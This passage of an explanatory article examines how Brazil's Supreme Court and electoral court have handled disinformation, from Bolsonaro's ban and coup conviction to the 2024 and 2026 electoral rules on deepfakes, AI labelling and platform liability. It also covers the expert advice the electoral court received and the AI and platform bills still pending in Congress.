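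The courts also put their reputation for impartiality at risk. Bolsonaro told his followers that the judges were political opponents, and each new measure against him made that easier to believe. In a 2021 survey, 49 percent of respondents agreed that judges on the Supreme Court (STF) were just like other politicians. In another survey, taken after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the STF on 8 January 2023, about 45 percent said they trusted the court and 44 percent said they did not. A year later, trust stood at 42 percent and distrust at nearly 51 percent.

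Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes warn against relying too much on these figures, which come from an exceptionally tense period and may not last. Trust fell by only about three points while distrust rose by about seven, so much of the change probably came from people who previously had no opinion. The figures also don't show that rulings on disinformation caused the change. They do make the two scholars' concern plausible, because a court that needs public support to stand up to a president would be weakened by losing it.

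Free speech may have suffered as well. Brazil has long restricted speech more tightly during election campaigns than at other times. Once judges see disinformation as a threat to democracy, they may apply the stricter standard all year round. The paper cites a November 2023 ruling in which the STF held a newspaper liable for a 1995 interview in which the interviewee accused a politician of a bomb attack. The court had earlier leaned towards a much more libertarian view of the press. One case is thin evidence of a trend, and the paper says it is too early to identify one. The STF's 2025 ruling on platform liability supports the concern better, since the duties it imposes apply outside elections and extend to political content such as praise for a coup.

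The paper also repeats Keller's earlier point that judges decide individual cases and cannot easily foresee the wider effects. By treating messaging apps as communication media, the TSE gained the power to punish politicians who misuse them. But the constitution gives broadcasters certain protections, and a judge who wants to block an app may now have to explain whether those protections also apply to the app.

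Ivar Hartmann, another Brazilian legal scholar, is more critical of the courts' record. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that Latin American courts had favoured powerful plaintiffs and suppressed speech "based on erratic legal reasoning". Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes quote him but still regard courts as legitimate judges of where free speech ends. They object instead to leaving courts to deal with disinformation almost alone.

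### From the 2024 article to the 2026 election

When the article appeared, Bolsonaro's appeal against his ban was still pending at the STF. The ban covered the 2026 election, and his son Flávio, a senator, ran instead. In the criminal case, a panel of five STF justices had convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025 of attempting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. Luiz Fux, the only dissenter, argued that the STF had no jurisdiction over Bolsonaro because he no longer held office. The conviction shows that the court could still hold a powerful politician to account after the crisis. The article had raised the concern that this might become harder. The conviction also put Moraes, who led the case, at the centre of the conflict again.

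The authors also expected politicians to use distrust of the STF to win support for limiting its powers. In November 2023 the Senate approved a constitutional amendment to restrict orders by individual justices. Much of the response to disinformation had depended on such orders. A committee of the lower house backed the amendment in October 2024, but the full house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

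Their most specific forecast was that the two STF justices Bolsonaro had appointed would be president and vice-president of the TSE in 2026, with the powers Moraes had used in 2022. One of them, Kassio Nunes Marques, was president on polling day, 4 October, according to Mendes (2026), in *Não temos indicativo de interferência internacional nas eleições, diz Nunes Marques*. He was one of the two judges who voted against banning Bolsonaro in 2023.

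The TSE continued its work against disinformation after the change of president. In July it signed new agreements with platforms, according to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Eleições 2026* (2026), and Nunes Marques called for a clear division of responsibilities between the court and the companies.

But Nunes Marques also used his powers in a way that fits the study's warning about individual judges. At the request of Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign, he suspended a channel that supported Lula. The TSE's inspector-general, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, revoked the order for lack of evidence, and Nunes Marques then had the channel investigated, as Bezerra (2026) reported on 12 October in *Nunes Marques manda apurar canal pró-Lula após reverter suspensão*. The episode shows that a president of the TSE could silence a political channel on weak evidence and that a colleague could stop him, but one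 reversed order does not prove that Bolsonaro's allies had captured the court. Cueva belongs to the Superior Court of Justice, so the correction came from a judge who does not sit on both of the high courts in the study.

The argument about impartiality continued after the election. Passos (2026) reports in *Sem citar nomes, Gilmar Mendes cobra imparcialidade no TSE* that in early November Gilmar Mendes, the longest-serving STF justice, called for impartiality at the TSE without naming anyone. Mendes said the judges had secured the rules of democracy by acting together, but warned that there were limits to what they could do as a group.

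## Elections, artificial intelligence and advice to Brazil's electoral court

Iglesias Keller has both studied and advised the TSE. In an ordinance of 19 December 2023, the TSE (2023) set up a committee on digital integrity and transparency on internet platforms in elections. Its members served in an honorary capacity and had no power to make rules. They answered questions and made suggestions on subjects that the court's departments brought to them.

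The group's ten members included Moraes, then the court's president, and Justice Cármen Lúcia, its vice-president. José Fernando Moraes Chuy, a court official, was the group's secretary. The seven outside experts were Iglesias Keller, Laura Schertel Mendes (the coordinator), Francisco Brito Cruz, Beatriz Kira, Bruno Bioni, Gabriel Fonseca and Nina Fernandes dos Santos. Most of them taught law or ran research organisations on digital policy.

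On the same day, the court appointed a separate working group under Cármen Lúcia to draft the rules for the 2024 municipal elections. The TSE adopted the resulting Regulation 23,732/2024 ten weeks later. The seven experts have since written that the committee and civil society helped shape the final text, but they do not say which provisions came from the committee, so the extent of Iglesias Keller's own influence is unknown.

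### What the 2024 rules added

The experts' account, *Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (Kira, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025), is a Weizenbaum discussion paper published in November 2025. It explains why Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, came to regulate platforms. For decades Brazilian campaigns ran mainly on free radio and television slots, so the TSE knew who was speaking and roughly how many people were listening. In 2018, Bolsonaro's supporters built WhatsApp groups for diabetics, football fans and Uber drivers, and sent each group tailored messages. Congress had updated the election law only the year before, mainly to let candidates pay to promote posts. The Electoral Code allows the TSE to issue the regulations an election needs, and the court has used this power to add digital rules in almost every cycle since.

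The paper examines five innovations in the 2024 regulation, one of which concerns microtargeting. Platforms, parties and candidates must let voters find out what personal data a campaign used to profile them, and campaigns must keep records of how they process such data. The strictest duty is an impact assessment, which a campaign may have to carry out when its profiling covers at least 10 percent of the voters in a constituency and also uses sensitive data or emerging technologies. The assessment describes the data, the possible harm to voters and the steps taken to reduce it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar requirement.

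Platforms must also keep public libraries of political advertisements, updated in real time. Each entry shows who paid, how much, for how long, which audience the advertiser chose and how many people the advertisement reached. Researchers and journalists must be able to search the library and retrieve its data automatically. Unlike most of the rules, this duty also applies between elections.

The regulation requires campaigns to disclose clearly when an image, recording or video is AI-generated. They may not use deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of a person's face or voice, to mislead voters or manipulate the election result. They also may not use a chatbot or avatar to impersonate a real person or fake a conversation with a candidate.

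The fourth innovation, Article 9-D, gives platforms a duty of care, which means they must take reasonable steps against harm before anyone complains. They must act to reduce the spread of claims that are "known to be false" or taken badly out of context and could damage an election, and they may not sell advertising or search placement for such claims. In election years, they must also assess how their recommendation systems might amplify them. The fifth, Article 9-E, makes platforms liable if they fail to remove certain content immediately during the campaign, without clearly requiring a court order first. This rule covers hate speech, threats to electoral institutions, crimes against democracy, disinformation and synthetic content without a proper label.

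### One fake video under the rules

Suppose that in 2024 a candidate for mayor posts an unlabelled AI-generated video in which his opponent seems to announce that she is leaving the race. Failing to label it is a violation, but the video would be unlawful even with a label because it imitates a real person to mislead voters. If a court finds that he broke the deepfake ban, he can lose his candidacy, or his office if he has already won.

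His opponent reports the video to the platform. Under the Marco Civil as it stood in 2024, the company could leave it up until a judge ordered its removal. Article 9-E instead required the company to remove it at once, because it was both disinformation and unlabelled synthetic content, or face civil liability and administrative penalties.

If he had also paid to promote the video, the platform should have refused the money. His opponent could look in the advertisement library to see how much he had spent and which voters he had targeted. An electoral court could then order the platform to show a correction free of charge, aimed at the people who had seen the fake.

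Much of this procedure was not tested in 2024. When Kira and colleagues asked the TSE about its case law, the court replied in May 2025 that it had found no precedents applying Article 9-D or 9-E. They also found no documented case of a court ordering a free correction. They suggest that the authorities were cautious about Article 9-E because its legal basis was uncertain. Other possible explanations include that platforms removed enough content under their agreements with the TSE, or that judges preferred older rules. The regulation may have influenced the companies without lawsuits, but the absence of cases makes that hard to establish.

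### Disputed powers and undefined words

The most serious objection is that the TSE may not have had the power to adopt Article 9-E. Critics accept that the court can specify how electoral law applies, but not that it can contradict a federal statute. Article 9-E set aside the Marco Civil's court-order rule for a large class of political content. Civil society groups also feared that platforms would delete too much content.

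The STF's 2025 ruling on platform liability weakened the objection about the TSE's powers, because it narrowed the court-order rule itself. The STF also expressly preserved the TSE's power to develop its own interpretations for elections. But the ruling doesn't settle who should have made the choice, because the permission came from another court, not Congress.

A TSE justice has defended the arrangement by arguing that Brazilian law, by delegating technological adjustments to the court, had allowed faster responses than the normal legislative process could, according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). This is a good argument for letting the court decide how a label should look or when a new tool falls under an existing ban. It is weaker for platform liability, which Congress had already dealt with by statute.

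The rules also left important terms unclear. Some regional electoral courts treated any digitally altered or fictional content as a deepfake, even when it was obviously a joke. Others punished only realistic content that was likely to deceive, so an exaggerated AI cartoon of a mayor could be unlawful in one state and lawful in another. Judges also considered whether content had gone viral, although the regulation set no threshold, so similar posts could be treated differently depending on how widely they had spread.

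The electoral law specialist Kelvin Emmanoel Gomes finds another problem with the distinction between deepfakes and other synthetic content. Generative AI can now create from scratch what once required altering an existing video, so the rules may treat similar content differently depending on how it was made.

The lack of a specialised regulator weakens enforcement. The TSE mainly has jurisdiction over parties and candidates, and no public body is responsible for checking platforms' risk assessments year-round. The court has also published little about how it applied the 2024 rules, which makes it hard to learn from them before the next election.

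Researchers at Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil found that generative AI was used less in the campaign than feared. They did document AI-generated jingles, unauthorised videos of candidates and fake intimate images of women running for office. Their findings do not show whether the rules reduced the amount of synthetic content, since nobody knows how much there would have been without the rules.

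### Assessing rules they had advised on

All eight of the paper's authors except Gabriel Wajman sat on the TSE's committee. The paper discloses at the start that some of its authors were members and lists the whole committee, so readers can work out which. Two of the authors also have ties to the organisations behind the findings on 2024. The committee's founding ordinance lists Fernandes dos Santos as director of Aláfia Lab and Bioni as a founder of Data Privacy Brasil.

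This makes the paper a well-informed account of the rules but not an independent evaluation of them. Readers should be most cautious about the authors' praise, particularly when they call the drafting process a "successful collaborative approach" and recommend that more experts join such committees. Their criticisms are easier to trust because they had less reason to make them. They report the doubts about the TSE's powers at length, and they recommend keeping the 2024 rules, except Article 9-E, for the 2026 presidential election.

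They ask the TSE to define terms such as "deepfake" and "virality", publish an assessment of how the 2024 rules worked, and keep holding public hearings. They also suggest applying rules on transparency, data protection and authentic content before the official three-month campaign. Influencers build their audiences long before then, and a candidate who recruits one gains an advantage that election-period rules don't cover.

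That last proposal is in some tension with Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes's warning that strict election-time limits on speech could spread to ordinary politics. Kira and colleagues recognise this danger and want to keep some distinction between the two periods, but they do not specify exactly how the rules should differ. An advertisement library can run all year at little risk because it restricts nobody's speech, whereas a permanent duty to remove misleading political content would be much harder to defend.

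Most of the larger recommendations are for Congress. The authors want it to adopt Bill 2338/2023, a general AI law with provisions on generative AI and labelling, and to pay particular attention to political communication. They also call for a platform law, either a revived Bill 2630/2020 or a similar new bill, and support a government bill to limit the market power of the largest digital companies. Their argument for a platform law draws partly on Europe, where the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act give companies clear duties. They fear that platforms will put their safety staff and money there and neglect Brazil outside election periods, but they give no figures on how companies divide their resources.

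### Iglesias Keller's own view

The paper has eight authors, so it is unclear which judgments are Iglesias Keller's. She gives her own views in a Weizenbaum Institute interview of 27 January 2026, *Electoral Oversight and the Realities of Digital Campaigning*. She describes the TSE's measures "less as a finished model and more as regulatory experimentation", and expects them to change with each election. She thinks the court was carrying out a mandate that Brazil's electoral system gives it, though she accepts that legal certainty and proportionality remain in dispute.

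In her view, temporary election rules cannot make large platforms properly accountable. She calls more investment in comprehensive platform and electoral legislation "indispensable". She also wants lawmakers to look at questions that are usually neglected, such as whether platforms treat politicians differently according to their size, money or ideology.

This is a milder view of judicial rule-making than the one in *Policy by judicialization*, but the two are compatible. There she had objected to policy made through individual lawsuits. The TSE wrote general rules in advance, after public hearings and with expert advice, although it still lacked an elected legislature's authority.

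Her research group studies AI more generally as a form of power, but in the interview and the paper she discusses it mainly as a problem for elections, covering deepfakes, labelling and data-driven targeting. Neither text covers AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risks from AI.

### The rules for October 2026

The TSE unanimously approved a new regulation on 2 March 2026, five weeks after the interview, with Nunes Marques as rapporteur. It had held a public hearing and received 326 suggestions for the rules on campaigning. *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) amends the existing rules and leaves most of the 2024 provisions in place.

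The main addition on AI is a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that period, nobody may publish, repost or promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Nunes Marques justified this as a way to prevent surprises at the most critical moment. If the fake withdrawal video appeared the day before the election, a judge would no longer need to decide whether it was realistic enough to deceive. However, the ban also covers harmless, clearly labelled videos.

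If a victim would find it excessively difficult for technical reasons to show that a video is fake, the judge can also reverse the burden of proof. The person responsible must then explain how they used AI and show that the information is true.

The court's rules prohibit companies that offer AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks, giving an opinion on how to vote, or generating sexual images of candidates. The court thus extended its regulation beyond what campaigns publish to include chatbots' private conversations with voters.

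The TSE did not follow the advice to leave out Article 9-E, and instead extended it to political violence against women and to copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered removed, including posts that are only "substantially equivalent". A separate provision requires platforms to remove, without a court order, claims that discredit the electronic voting system if they are false or lack technical proof. The platform must give the user its reasons and a chance to appeal. "Lack technical proof" is broad, since a voter with an honest doubt about a voting machine could rarely prove it. Iglesias Keller's older objection to content laws, that someone must decide what is true, applies especially to this provision.

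Some of the changes are closer to what the paper recommended. Platforms must now submit compliance plans with measurable indicators, which could supply the data that was missing in 2024. The court also relaxed some limits on speech. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the justices allowed spontaneous political expression in universities, schools and social movements before the campaign, to avoid the censorship seen in earlier elections. Writing for three Brazilian civil society organisations, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) found important advances and problems in the new regulation in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*.

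The amendments do not define "deepfake" or "virality", so the courts still had to work out case by case what counts as a deepfake. In May 2026 the TSE ruled on a video from the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza. Its judgment, *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), describes the deepfake ban as "objective", which suggests that a violation does not require proof of intent to deceive. On 1 September, a month before the vote, the court was again considering the scope of the ban. Its decision could affect more than 50 cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026), including videos that simulated political endorsements and polls that had never taken place.

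Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports that researchers found 403 electoral court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a rise of 356 percent in 2026. Because the figures count decisions, they may reflect stricter rules and plaintiffs being more willing to sue, as well as more deepfakes. In August, the TSE (2026) again turned to outside experts, creating a council of specialists from ten fields to advise its president on disinformation and AI.

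### The two bills in Congress

Congress has passed neither of the bills that Kira and colleagues recommend. Bill 2630/2020 would have required platforms to find and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, and would have created a council to oversee them. The Senate approved it in 2020, and the lower house came close to voting on it in May 2023. Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, right-wing legislators called it censorship, and by 2024 Congress had effectively abandoned it.

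Congress can still legislate on platforms when enough members agree, as it did in 2025 with a law to protect children online. The AI bill has better prospects than the platform bill, and the Senate has already passed it. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that in June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, said the text was still in preparation and depended on talks with the Senate. By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, three days before polling day, the lower house was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Brazil therefore went into its presidential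 election with the TSE's rules on AI but no general AI law.
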